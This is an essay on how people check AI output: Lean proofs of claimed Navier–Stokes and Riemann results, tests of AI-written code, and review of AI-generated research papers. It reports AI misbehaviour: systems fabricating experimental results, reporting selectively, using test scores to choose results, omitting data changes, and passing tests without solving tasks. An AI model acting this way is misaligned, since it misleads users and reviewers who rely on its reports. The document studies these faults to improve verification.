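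Suppose, for example, that when an AI can't prove a false claim, in 5% of cases it writes a faulty formal statement that it can prove. False claims then pass Lean 5% of the time, so the likelihood ratio of a pass is at most 20. If an expert compares each formal statement with the original claim and catches 90% of the faulty ones, only 0.5% of false claims pass both checks, and the ratio can be as high as 200. She needs to read only the statement and the definitions behind it, not the proof.

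### The Navier–Stokes announcement

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether an idealised fluid in three dimensions that starts out moving smoothly must always keep moving smoothly. The alternative is a *blowup*, in which the speed somewhere in the fluid grows without limit within a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each one.

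On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a blowup. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents produced the proof 88 hours after the effort began, and GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and verify a Lean version. OpenAI published the Lean code and a 166-page written proof. Howlett reported the same day, in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (2026), that certification in Lean "all but guarantees" the proof is correct.

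That is a fair description of the Lean proof. The Lean proof does not show whether the written proof is also correct, or whether the theorem answers the question mathematicians cared about.

#### Is the formal theorem proved?

The result of OpenAI's proof is almost certainly correct. The mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano confirmed to the public broadcaster NPR that the Lean code compiled as expected, and he described a consensus among mathematicians that the result is correct. The most detailed criticism of the proof also accepts this.

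#### Is the written argument correct?

Mathematicians mostly believe the AI's proof is correct, but largely because of the Lean code. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Gómez-Serrano says that the manuscript "is not written for humans". Tristan Buckmaster, a specialist in fluid equations who had been working on a rival proof with AI tools, calls it terribly written. If few people can follow the manuscript, mathematicians' confidence in it depends on whether the Lean code checks the same argument.

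In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (October 2026), Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argued that when Lean accepts a chatbot's translation of a proof, this doesn't show that the original proof is right. Their first example is the school-level claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. At x = 0 the original expression is 1 and this factorisation gives −1, so the proof fails. The chatbot returned Lean code with the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation would conclude that the wrong proof was right.

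They then compared parts of OpenAI's manuscript with the corresponding Lean code. Lemma 8.6 concerns an equation whose solution may be less well-behaved than its input. Inequality (8.19) bounds the solution's derivatives up to order m, using the input's derivatives up to order m + 4. The closest Lean theorem needs the input's derivatives up to order m + 5. To control the solution's second derivatives, for example, the manuscript uses six derivatives of the input and the Lean code uses seven. The Lean theorem is therefore weaker and doesn't establish the manuscript's inequality.

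The difference comes from how each proof adds up an infinite series. Both split the input into waves of different frequencies. Consider the waves of frequency about n:

1. Taking m derivatives of the solution multiplies the size of such a wave by about n^m.
2. Solving the equation can multiply it by up to about n more.
3. If the input has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the wave's original size is at most about 1/n^(m + 4).
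4. Multiplying these together leaves at most about 1/n³ for each wave.
5. In two dimensions the number of such waves is roughly proportional to n, so together they contribute about 1/n².

The sum of 1/n² over all n is finite, which gives the manuscript's bound. The Lean proof uses one more derivative, so its terms shrink faster and its sum is also finite. The written argument looks right on this point, though the Lean code doesn't confirm it. The discrepancy doesn't affect the main theorem, because the lemma's functions have derivatives of every order and the Lean proof succeeds with the weaker bound.

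In the other main example, the manuscript and the Lean version differ more. Inequality (10.19) in the manuscript limits the effect of a difference in pressure between two supposed solutions. The Lean version includes an extra quantity, which measures how sharply the velocity changes, and reaches its bound by a different method. The manuscript's inequality can't be derived directly from the Lean one, so anyone who wants to check (10.19) has to read the manuscript's argument for it.

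Bastounis and colleagues explain why this happens. An AI translating a written proof into Lean revises its translation until Lean accepts it. This procedure doesn't reward staying close to the original, and if the original contains a mistake, the AI can succeed only by departing from it. Translating the Lean code back into English doesn't solve the problem, because someone would have to check that translation too.

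The paper also proves that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is in general harder than the *halting problem*, the problem of deciding, for any computer program, whether it will ever stop. No program can solve the halting problem in every case. This result rules out a method that works for all texts, but people can still compare a particular lemma with a particular piece of code, as the paper does.

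They also consulted GPT-6 Astra for their comparisons, after telling it they were concerned about mistranslation. Its agreement with a worry they had already expressed is weak evidence. But its answers pointed to particular inequalities and named parts of the Lean code, which the authors examined and other readers can look up.

Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, the Lean check covers only one of them. The company had described the code as a formalisation of the *results* in its papers, which is accurate if "results" means the final theorems but misleads readers who take the word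 to include every lemma.

#### Is it the problem people meant?

Under the official statement of the prize problem, by Charles Fefferman of Princeton University, there are four ways to solve it. Two are proofs that smooth flows last forever. The other two, labeled C and D, are proofs that smooth flows can break down, and they allow an outside force, such as the push of a propeller, to act on the fluid. OpenAI's theorem establishes C and D. In the theorem, the fluid starts at rest and a force sets it in motion.

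The force has to be *smooth*, meaning roughly that it has no sudden jumps or infinite values. Without that condition, the theorem would be easy, because one could pick any flow whose speed becomes infinite and define the force as whatever the equations need to produce it. A Lean proof of a statement that left out the condition would therefore establish almost nothing, however long it was. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whose work both AI-assisted teams relied on, had already produced blowups by adding together infinitely many well-behaved solutions. But the combined force wasn't smooth, as Quanta Magazine explains, and making it smooth was the hard part.

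Although the force is smooth, some mathematicians would have preferred a fluid that breaks down without one. Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, describes the proof as seemingly eligible for the prize, but only through "a controversial loophole". Fefferman was thrilled and considered the problem solved. The official wording supports his view because it has allowed a force since 2000. Lean can't settle the dispute, which is about which question was worth asking.

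On 11 September the Clay Institute announced that the problem had "apparently been settled" and promised an unhurried review, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. Its prize rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years and to have won general acceptance. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. On 20 November Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a 79-page paper that claims a blowup with no outside force. By late November they had not released a file of numerical data that a key step depends on, so nobody outside the team could fully check the claim.

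### Proofs that nobody has read in full

For some recent results, experts have checked the formal statement and relied on Lean for nearly everything else. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced progress on another Millennium problem, concerning Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. A model had proved that the theory is mathematically sound, but not the other half of the problem, which concerns the masses of the theory's particles. Five outside physicists assessed the result.

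Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that mathematicians checked that the Lean formalisation corresponded to the problem, declared themselves satisfied on 10 November and published the code, which runs to about a million lines. They wrote that they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. The written proof was still unpublished at the time, so other mathematicians could check only the formal theorem.

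On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be distributed. He released 17 million lines of Lean code but no conventional paper. The next day, the organisation that develops Lean and another that supports its shared library of mathematics certified the statement and the proof.

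Several separate proof-checkers verified the proof. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all of them have unnoticed bugs. That is true of the formal theorem, but the checkers all used the same statement of it, so none would have caught a mistake there. Checking the statement was therefore as important as checking the proof. It was also much less work, because the hypothesis takes a few lines to state once the library has defined the function it concerns.

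The largest test of this approach came in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. Understanding AI counts 706 significant results. Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors. The two groups call for different checks:

- **With a Lean proof.** Someone has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem in the manuscript. If it does, the theorem is true, but the written proof may still contain mistakes, as it may in the Navier–Stokes case.
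- **Without a Lean proof.** A specialist has to read the argument. In First Proof's second batch, fewer than half of the solutions passed such a reading, though those came from weaker, publicly available models.

At the rate referees worked at Harvard, reading all 722 manuscripts would take about 555 specialists two days, or longer if the manuscripts exceed First Proof's 12-page limit. Lean checks formalised proofs much faster, so specialists need to check only the statements and the unformalised results.

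A missing Lean proof may be a warning. If a company can easily produce formal proofs and publishes many of them, a reader may suspect that it tried and failed to formalise its other results, just as buyers in Milgrom's model suspect a seller who doesn't show his certificate. But the reason may be innocent. For example, some areas of mathematics still lack basic definitions in Lean, and a proof that relies on them takes much more work to formalise.

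### Knowing that a theorem is true without knowing why

Many mathematicians object that a checked proof may teach them nothing. James Maynard of the University of Oxford told NPR that extracting any human understanding from OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof had been very difficult, and said that understanding had been the point. Gómez-Serrano complained that the manuscript doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine. A First Proof referee similarly criticized ChatGPT's correct solution to problem 6 for following the human strategy "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out".

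Engineers who need only the theorem can use it without understanding the proof, but mathematicians usually want the proof's ideas because they hope to apply them elsewhere. Terence Tao of UCLA said in March 2026 that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to require new mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. A 17-million-line proof may contain such an idea, but someone has to find it before mathematicians can use it elsewhere.

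Understanding also helps with the one check Lean can't do. Someone who knows why blowups are hard to produce with a smooth force would be suspicious of a formal proof that never used the smoothness, even if the code compiles.

A proof can be formally checked before it is clearly explained. Buckmaster and Alpöge had a Lean-verified proof of a related result by 22 August. Buckmaster described the first AI-written proof that Alpöge sent him as "the most horrendous I have ever read". The two planned to write a more elegant version, but published early once OpenAI learned of their progress. Buckmaster apologised for one of the resulting papers, which he called "AI slop". He and Alpöge already knew that the theorem was true, so the main effect of the rush was that readers got a worse explanation.

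Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a 900-page candidate proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI assistance and shared the draft with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. They are still working through it. Alpöge's code doesn't establish that Masullo's proof is correct, because an argument for a true conclusion can still contain a mistake.

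## Code: explanations, review and tests

A Lean proof covers every case of a theorem, but programmers seldom prove that their programs are correct. Someone who gets a program from an AI usually relies on easier checks, such as reading the AI's explanation, reading the code, or *testing* the program by running it on inputs for which she knows the correct outputs. The explanation is the AI's own justification. The code is what the AI's claim is about, so anyone who reads it correctly can see exactly what the program does. A test result can be independent evidence, depending on who wrote the test.

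### A fault at one value

Suppose a shop charges €5 for delivery, but delivers orders of €50 or more free. The owner asks an AI for a function that works out the fee, and gets this:

```
def delivery_fee(total):
    if total > 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

The AI explains that the function compares the order total with the free-delivery threshold, so that orders that qualify get free delivery and all others pay the standard €5. That describes the rule the owner wanted, and nothing in it points to a fault. But `>` means "more than", so a customer who spends exactly €50 pays €5. A careful reader of the code could notice this by comparing the symbol with the words "or more". The owner tries four orders instead:

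| Order total | Right fee | Fee from the function | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20 | €5 | €5 | Pass |
| €80 | €0 | €0 | Pass |
| €120 | €0 | €0 | Pass |
| €50 | €0 | €5 | Fail |

*Coverage* is the share of a program's code that runs during its tests. The tests at €20 and €80 run every line of this function and follow both paths out of the `if`, so coverage reaches 100% without a test at €50. Low coverage is useful for spotting code that nobody has tested, but even full coverage doesn't show that the code gives the right result for every input.

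A stricter measure, *mutation testing*, makes small changes to a program and counts how many the tests detect. Changing `>` to `>=` would correct this function, but the fees for €20, €80 and €120 would stay the same. Those three tests pass whether or not the function has this fault, so their likelihood ratio for this fault is 1.

Adding random tests wouldn't help much. The function is wrong for one of the 10,001 possible totals from €0.00 to €100.00, so 100 random tests would have about a 1% chance of finding the error. Customers might find it much sooner, because some will add items until they reach exactly €50. Programmers therefore deliberately test values at and around a boundary, which in this case are €49.99, €50.00 and €50.01.

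### What readers miss

Many people who use AI-written code can't read it, so they can judge it only by its explanation. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) asked ten marketing and sales professionals to find faults in an AI's analyses of a TV company's sales data. They saw explanations of the analyses but not the code. Each task came with a warning that the AI often made mistakes, and the three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay. Participants still missed many flaws that could have led to bad business decisions.

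One task was to work out how much sales would rise if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200. The AI had tried only $1,000, which is like testing the delivery function only at €80. Five of the ten participants noticed. In a second survey, with new participants and explanations divided into clear steps, eight of nine noticed. When each step also listed two alternative methods, only four of nine did. The groups were small, but the results suggest that clear steps can help people notice such an error and that extra material can distract them.

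Virk and Liu edited the explanations where necessary to make them describe the code accurately. The shop owner is worse off because the explanation of her function hides the fault.

Programmers can compare an explanation with the code, but this may not help them much. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers. An *assertion* is a line of code that states a condition and stops the program with an error if it is false. An assertion for the delivery function could state that the fee is always €0 or €5. Each participant saw ten short functions with assertions written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and judged whether each assertion was right for its function.

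Participants correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, so they approved 51% of the incorrect assertions. Their approval had a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, which should raise belief in an assertion from 50% to only 59%. They were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong, and more experienced programmers did no better.

Explanations brought no overall improvement. Those that left out one of the assertion's conditions made people less accurate than complete explanations did. They also made people more confident than having no explanation did (4.25 out of 5, compared with 3.99), without making them more accurate. Accuracy was 54% with the incomplete explanations and 63% with none, a drop that could be due to chance.

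The assertion that fooled most people tested a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, without duplicates. For [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1]. The assertion looked plausible but didn't remove duplicates, so it required [1, 1] and would have reported an error in a correct program. Only 10% of those who saw it noticed the mistake.

In a follow-up, ten programmers thought aloud as they judged assertions. They often worked through an input that would break an assertion, but mostly to confirm a suspicion they already had. Someone without a suspicion is less likely to try such an input, which is a good reason to test boundaries routinely.

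Beginners often can't check AI-written code by reading it, because they can't work out what it does. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, Zi, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 32 students from introductory programming courses functions written by Code Llama, an older model, and asked what the functions would return for given inputs. The students succeeded on 32.5% of 160 tasks. Some struggled with unfamiliar Python, and some trusted the code too readily.

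### Who writes the tests

If the AI writes the tests, they may repeat its mistake. An AI that took "€50 or more" to mean "more than €50" could write a boundary test that requires a €5 fee at €50, and the faulty function would pass. The owner may still catch the mistake by reading the test, because she is more likely to notice that "An order of €50 costs €5 to deliver" is wrong than to notice a missing equals sign. A single example like this should also be easier to judge than the general assertions in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, although they didn't compare the two.

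If the user writes the tests, the expected results come from someone who knows what she wants. But people tend to test ordinary cases, and in an experiment by Wen and colleagues, training a model on two easy tests per problem made evaluators accept more of its wrong programs. It is better for the user to write her tests before she sees the code, because afterwards she may copy the expected results from the program's output and so record any fault as correct behaviour.

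A third party can write tests and hide them from the AI. Models sometimes pass tests without solving the task, and this is harder when they can't see the tests. Hidden tests also help the person who has to repair the code. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) describes a university programming course in which 917 students used an AI to write short C programs. A website ran each program against hidden tests. If the program passed, the website had the AI plant a small bug, checked that the altered program still ran but failed a test, and showed the student that version instead. In one case, the bug made a sorting program's inner loop start from the wrong position.

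The students edited the code directly more often, and their next attempt succeeded more often, when the AI's program had a planted bug than when it failed without one. Failures without a planted bug were usually caused by the student's prompt. The study can't show how many students would have found the planted bugs by reading alone, because they all saw which test had failed and had been warned that the AI was likely to make mistakes. But a failed test gives a reader proof of a fault and an input that triggers it, which the programmers judging assertions lacked.

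### Tests that reject correct programs

Hidden tests can also be wrong. AI companies have widely used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from open-source Python projects, to compare their models. For each problem, the model receives a description of a fault and the code from before a human programmer fixed it, then writes its own fix, called a *patch*. Hidden tests, including those that came with the human fix, determine whether the patch passes.

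OpenAI released the set in 2024 after having three experts review every candidate problem to remove faulty ones. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and at least 59.4% of the problems turned out to have tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI distinguishes two main faults:

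- **Tests that are too narrow (35.5%).** These require a detail that a correct solution doesn't need. In one problem, the tests load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description. A fix that works but uses another name fails at once, as if the owner's test had rejected a correct delivery function because the AI hadn't called it `shipping_cost`.
- **Tests that are too wide (18.8%).** These check for things the description never asked for. In one case, the human programmer had fixed three problems together. The description covers one of them, but the tests cover all three.

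The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model often failed. It amounts to 82 problems, so about 16% of the full set is faulty if none of the other problems are. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the share of flawed problems in the full set at 5% to 10%. OpenAI's selection is good for finding tests that are too strict, because correct solutions fail them, but poor for finding tests that are too lenient, because a problem looks solved when its tests accept wrong patches.

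The audit also found that the tests were no longer fully hidden. The projects are public, so models can learn the human fixes during training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce parts of a fix or a problem description word for word. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the information given. One needed a setting called `edit_only` that the description didn't explicitly require, and in its chain of thought, the model recalled that a later version of the software had introduced it. Passing such a test shows what the model remembers, but is little evidence of how well it would fix a new fault.

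OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. According to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*, the company later found serious faults in about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks also.

### Would the maintainers accept it?

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares the results of SWE-bench Verified's tests with the judgments of *maintainers*, the people who decide which changes enter an open-source project. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 296 patches by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and they didn't know which patches came from an AI.

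The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so some of their rejections must reflect personal judgement or changed standards. METR therefore treated 68% as the maximum. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, for example, its adjusted score would be 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the tests, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

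Some of the rejected patches were untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the software or didn't fix the reported fault, so the tests had missed real errors. Over successive Claude models, patches that failed outright became less common relative to working patches with poor code.

METR also checked whether the tests had rejected valid patches. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found valid patches for only one problem. This is far below the rate in OpenAI's audit, but the two measure different things. OpenAI asked whether a test *could* reject a correct solution, and chose problems where this was likely. METR's maintainers judged patches that had actually failed, most of which were wrong.

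The maintainers worked without the automatic checks they would normally use, which may have made them more cautious. The models also had only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise a patch after criticism. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable patches. Its result applies to someone who adds a model's first patch that passes the tests to her project without reading it.

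### Security, design and unstated requirements

A typical test checks that a program works for an ordinary user, while security depends on what the program allows an attacker to do. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) reports an early and influential experiment on code security with 47 people, mostly students. Thirty-three could use an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex, a model now long out of date, and 14 worked without AI.

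One task in the study by Perry and colleagues was to write a function that adds a student's name and age to a database. Of the participants with the assistant, 36% wrote code open to *SQL injection*, in which an attacker types a database command where the program expects a name, compared with 7% of those without it. A test with the name "Anna" would pass whether or not the code was vulnerable. In another task, a participant ran his own tests on the assistant's code for signing messages and submitted the code when it passed, although it was insecure. People with the assistant also tended to be more confident than the control group that their answers were secure. But the control group was small, and when the researchers pooled all five tasks and allowed for participants' backgrounds, the difference in security fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056).

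Newer studies haven't confirmed that AI makes code less secure. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) had 159 developers build a small website with user accounts, using the free version of Google's Gemini, the paid version or no AI. Security did not differ significantly between the groups, though more experienced programmers wrote more secure code.

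*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that AI made programs more likely to work but didn't make them safe. The researchers gave 44 professional developers two tasks each, one with GitHub Copilot and one without, and told them that security would count. On the harder task, connecting an application to a Gmail account, 20 of the 22 solutions written with Copilot worked, compared with 10 of the 22 written without it. None of the solutions to either task was fully secure.

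The easier task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. All 44 programs worked, but none checked that the security certificate it received named the server it was trying to reach. Without this check, an attacker's server can pose as the real one. A test that connects to the real server would never reveal the problem. Only three of the 22 developers who worked without Copilot on this task, and one of the 22 who used it, recognised that their programs were insecure.

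When Mousavi and colleagues asked Copilot to improve the finished programs according to security best practices, it corrected 13 of 14 programs that could have used outdated encryption and added the missing name check in 42% of cases. But it never mentioned several standard protections that were missing from the Gmail programs. A reviewer working from a published list of known attacks would have looked for them. Human review may also matter more than it used to, since *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) finds that developers who use AI now seem to think about security when they review code rather than when they write it.

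Reviewers can also object to a design that works today but will cause trouble later. Suppose the AI wrote the shop's €50 threshold for free delivery separately into the product page, the basket and the invoices, and every test passes. A year later the owner raises the threshold to €60, but someone changes only two of the three places, and the shop charges customers for delivery it had promised them free. A reviewer could have asked the AI to store the number in one place.

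Tests based on a request also can't settle what the request left open. If a customer buys €60 of goods and uses a €15 voucher, it's unclear from the owner's rule whether delivery is free. The AI's function uses whatever total the rest of the program passes to it, so the answer depends on a choice nobody made deliberately. A reviewer who knows the shop can ask the owner what she wants and add a test for it.

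## Reviewing the write-up of AI-generated research

In *peer review*, a journal or conference asks a few researchers to recommend whether to accept a paper. These reviewers usually see only the paper's description of the research, though they sometimes read the code too. If an AI did the research, the paper is the AI's justification for its results. The study's *artifacts* (its code, data and logs) can show whether the AI did what the paper describes.

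Reviewers mostly don't check a paper's details. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, asks reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but not to verify every line. Submissions have also grown so fast that many papers go to reviewers who don't know the topic well.

The verdict on a paper depends partly on who reviews it. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. They disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and the results imply that a second committee would reject about half of the papers that the first accepted. Both figures can be right because the conference rejects most submissions. If each committee accepts 24 of 100 papers and they disagree on 24, then each rejects 12 of the 24 papers that the other accepts.

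Many of these disagreements may concern importance or novelty, so they don't show that either committee got the facts wrong. But they make a single acceptance fairly weak evidence that a paper is good, and even weaker evidence that its results are correct.

### AI-written papers that passed review

The AI Scientist, a system developed by the Tokyo company Sakana AI with university researchers, proposes an experiment, writes and runs the code, and writes the paper. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team submitted three papers by the system's second version to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 papers came from an AI, but not which ones. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average threshold for acceptance. The organisers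 said they would very probably have accepted it, but the team withdrew it as planned. The other two papers did not meet the threshold.

The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and the team's own researchers thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. People picked out the most promising work at each stage and, before submitting a paper, checked that its code ran and correctly implemented the idea. The workshop's reviewers therefore saw only papers that had passed this check, which reviewers seldom make themselves.

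Other papers by AI systems have been accepted. Kirgis and colleagues list Zochi, a system whose developer, Intology, reported a paper accepted at the main ACL conference in 2025, a more selective venue. People helped prepare that manuscript and answer its reviewers. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) mentions a workshop paper by a system called Carl. Human experts had to approve Carl's output at three points.

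Kirgis and colleagues warn that such acceptances reveal little about how reliably a system does good research. Generating a paper is cheap, so a developer can submit many and announce only those accepted, much as an AI can run 20 tests and report only the one that succeeded. Lu and colleagues disclosed their two failures and submitted to no other venue. For other systems, a reader needs to know how many papers the developer submitted to interpret one success.

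### Invented papers and AI reviewers

*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICLR 2026 had 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews. That volume makes it tempting to have an AI do some of the reviewing.

Lu and colleagues built an AI reviewer and compared its decisions on ICLR papers with the conference's own. For a human standard, they used the agreement between the two NeurIPS committees of 2021. The AI and the human reviewers both had a *balanced accuracy* of 66%, which is the average of a reviewer's accuracy on accepted papers and on rejected papers. But the AI erred towards accepting papers, and the humans towards rejecting them. The human reviewers accepted 17% of the papers that the other committee rejected, while the AI accepted 52% of the 2025 papers that ICLR rejected. If the conference's decision is the standard, a human acceptance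 had a likelihood ratio of about 2.8 and an AI acceptance only about 1.6.

Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *BadScientist*, tested whether AI reviewers would accept research that never took place. They had GPT-5 write machine-learning papers without running any experiments. It made up the results and then produced graphs, tables and text to go with them. It used five tactics, separately and all together:

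- claiming extraordinary improvements over earlier methods
- comparing the new method only with rivals that made it look good
- adding precise statistics and links to code that would appear later
- polishing the layout, terminology and cross-references
- presenting a mathematical proof with a hidden gap

Three OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) reviewed the papers. Jiang and colleagues set realistic acceptance thresholds by having the same models score 200 real ICLR submissions. The AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of the invented papers, depending on the tactics used. Even if they had accepted every genuine paper, they would have been only about 1.2 times as likely to accept a genuine paper as the most successful kind of fake.

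No people reviewed these papers, so the 82% is not an estimate of how often human reviewers would be fooled. The three models are also old now. On the other hand, the writing system had no information about its reviewers and got no feedback from them, so someone who practised against a particular AI reviewer might fool it more often.

The AI reviewers often raised concerns about a paper's integrity in their comments but still gave it a score high enough for acceptance. An editor who read only the scores would have missed the warnings. Even when Jiang and colleagues told the models to look for fabrication, detection was barely better than chance.

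### Faults that the paper leaves out

A research system can also mislead readers after running real experiments. Luo and colleagues tested The AI Scientist v2 and another open-source system, Agent Laboratory, for four faults: choosing easy benchmarks (datasets for comparing methods), letting test data leak into training, misusing measures of success, and reporting results selectively.

They invented the task so that it could not have appeared in either system's training data. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether the right answer is "accept" or "reject". For example, the rule might require exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. The system has to develop a program that learns the rule from examples, test the program and write a paper about it.

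To test for the first fault, the researchers had each system choose four benchmarks from a list of 20 of varying difficulty. The benchmark names were random, but the list included a supposed best score so far for each, and easier benchmarks had higher scores. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list, regardless of difficulty, in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist made 47% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels. When the researchers removed the scores, that share fell to 18%, about what random choice would give.

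To detect leakage, Luo and colleagues secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the answers in the test data. Even a program that had found the true rule would then match only about 80% or 70% of the answers, so a much higher score would suggest that the system had trained on the test data. Neither system trained on the test data, but both sometimes used only part of the data or made up their own, and their papers didn't always disclose it. In three runs where the honest maximum was about 80% or 70%, the AI Scientist reported 100% accuracy, which would have looked like an excellent result to a reader who didn't know about the flipped answers.

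Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist could choose between two equally valid measures of success, and the researchers had arranged the test data so that results would look better on one of them. Neither system consistently picked that measure, but their choices were arbitrary. When one of the measures came first in the instructions, Agent Laboratory reported only that one in all 20 runs, but when the other came first, it usually reported both. The AI Scientist often replaced them with measures of its own.

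The clearest fault was selective reporting. A researcher is supposed to choose between versions of a program by their results on training and validation data, and use the test data only once, at the end. Otherwise, she may pick a version that was just lucky on the test. Luo and colleagues gave each system five candidate experiments, ranked from best to worst on every measure, and recorded its choice. They then reversed the test scores and changed nothing else. A system that ignored the test scores would have chosen as before. The AI Scientist selected the top-ranked candidate in 82% of trials before the reversal and 31.5% after it. It had never selected the bottom-ranked candidate before, but now did so in 49% of trials. Agent Laboratory's choices shifted in the same direction, though less.

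To test whether a reviewer could have noticed the faults, Luo and colleagues had an AI auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, look for each fault in 200 projects, half of which had it. The auditor saw either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code.

| Fault | Faulty projects missed: paper alone → with logs and code | Sound projects wrongly flagged: paper alone → with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
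| Benchmark choice | 33% → 13% | 52% → 42% |
| Data leakage | 53% → 17% | 56% → 22% |
| Misuse of measures | 58% → 24% | 44% → 29% |
| Selective reporting | 68% → 33% | 25% → 27% |
| All four | 53% → 22% | 44% → 30% |

The auditor was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. If half of all projects are sound, a clean verdict based on the paper alone should raise confidence that a project is sound from 50% to only 51%, while one based on the paper, logs and code should raise it to about 76%.

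The test was somewhat biased against finding faults from the paper alone. Leakage and misuse of measures were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers planted examples by hand. To plant a leak, they edited the code and changed the logs to match. Unless they also changed the paper, no reader could have found the leak in it. But a human reviewer faces the same problem when an AI doesn't report a leak. A more serious limitation is that the auditor was one inexpensive AI model, so the 51% may underestimate what an expert could detect from a paper.

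The study exists in two versions with different figures. In the journal version, *The more you automate, the less you see* (October 2026), Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah give the auditor's accuracy as 53.7% with the paper alone and 81.5% with the logs and code. Liu and colleagues quote these newer figures. Access to the logs and code therefore improved accuracy by about 28 percentage points in the later version, compared with 23 in the earlier one. Both versions recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with any paper that an AI system produced autonomously.

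### Human reviewers with access to the artifacts

Human reviewers got the code and logs for the papers of FARS, a fully automated research system made by the company Analemma. In its first public run, FARS worked for 417 hours and wrote 166 papers on AI, at a cost of about $1,120 each. Analemma published all of them, including the weak ones and those with negative results, so readers know that it didn't hide failures.

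Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FARS*, report 282 reviews of 140 of these papers by 55 volunteers. Reviewers scored each paper from 0 to 10 in steps of two, with 6 as the threshold for acceptance. The average score was 3.17, and nobody gave more than 6. Sixteen papers averaged 6, but 14 of them had only one reviewer. The other two were among the 95 papers with at least two reviewers. A paper with one reviewer can average 6 because that reviewer was generous, so two out of 95 is a better guide to how many would pass a normal review.

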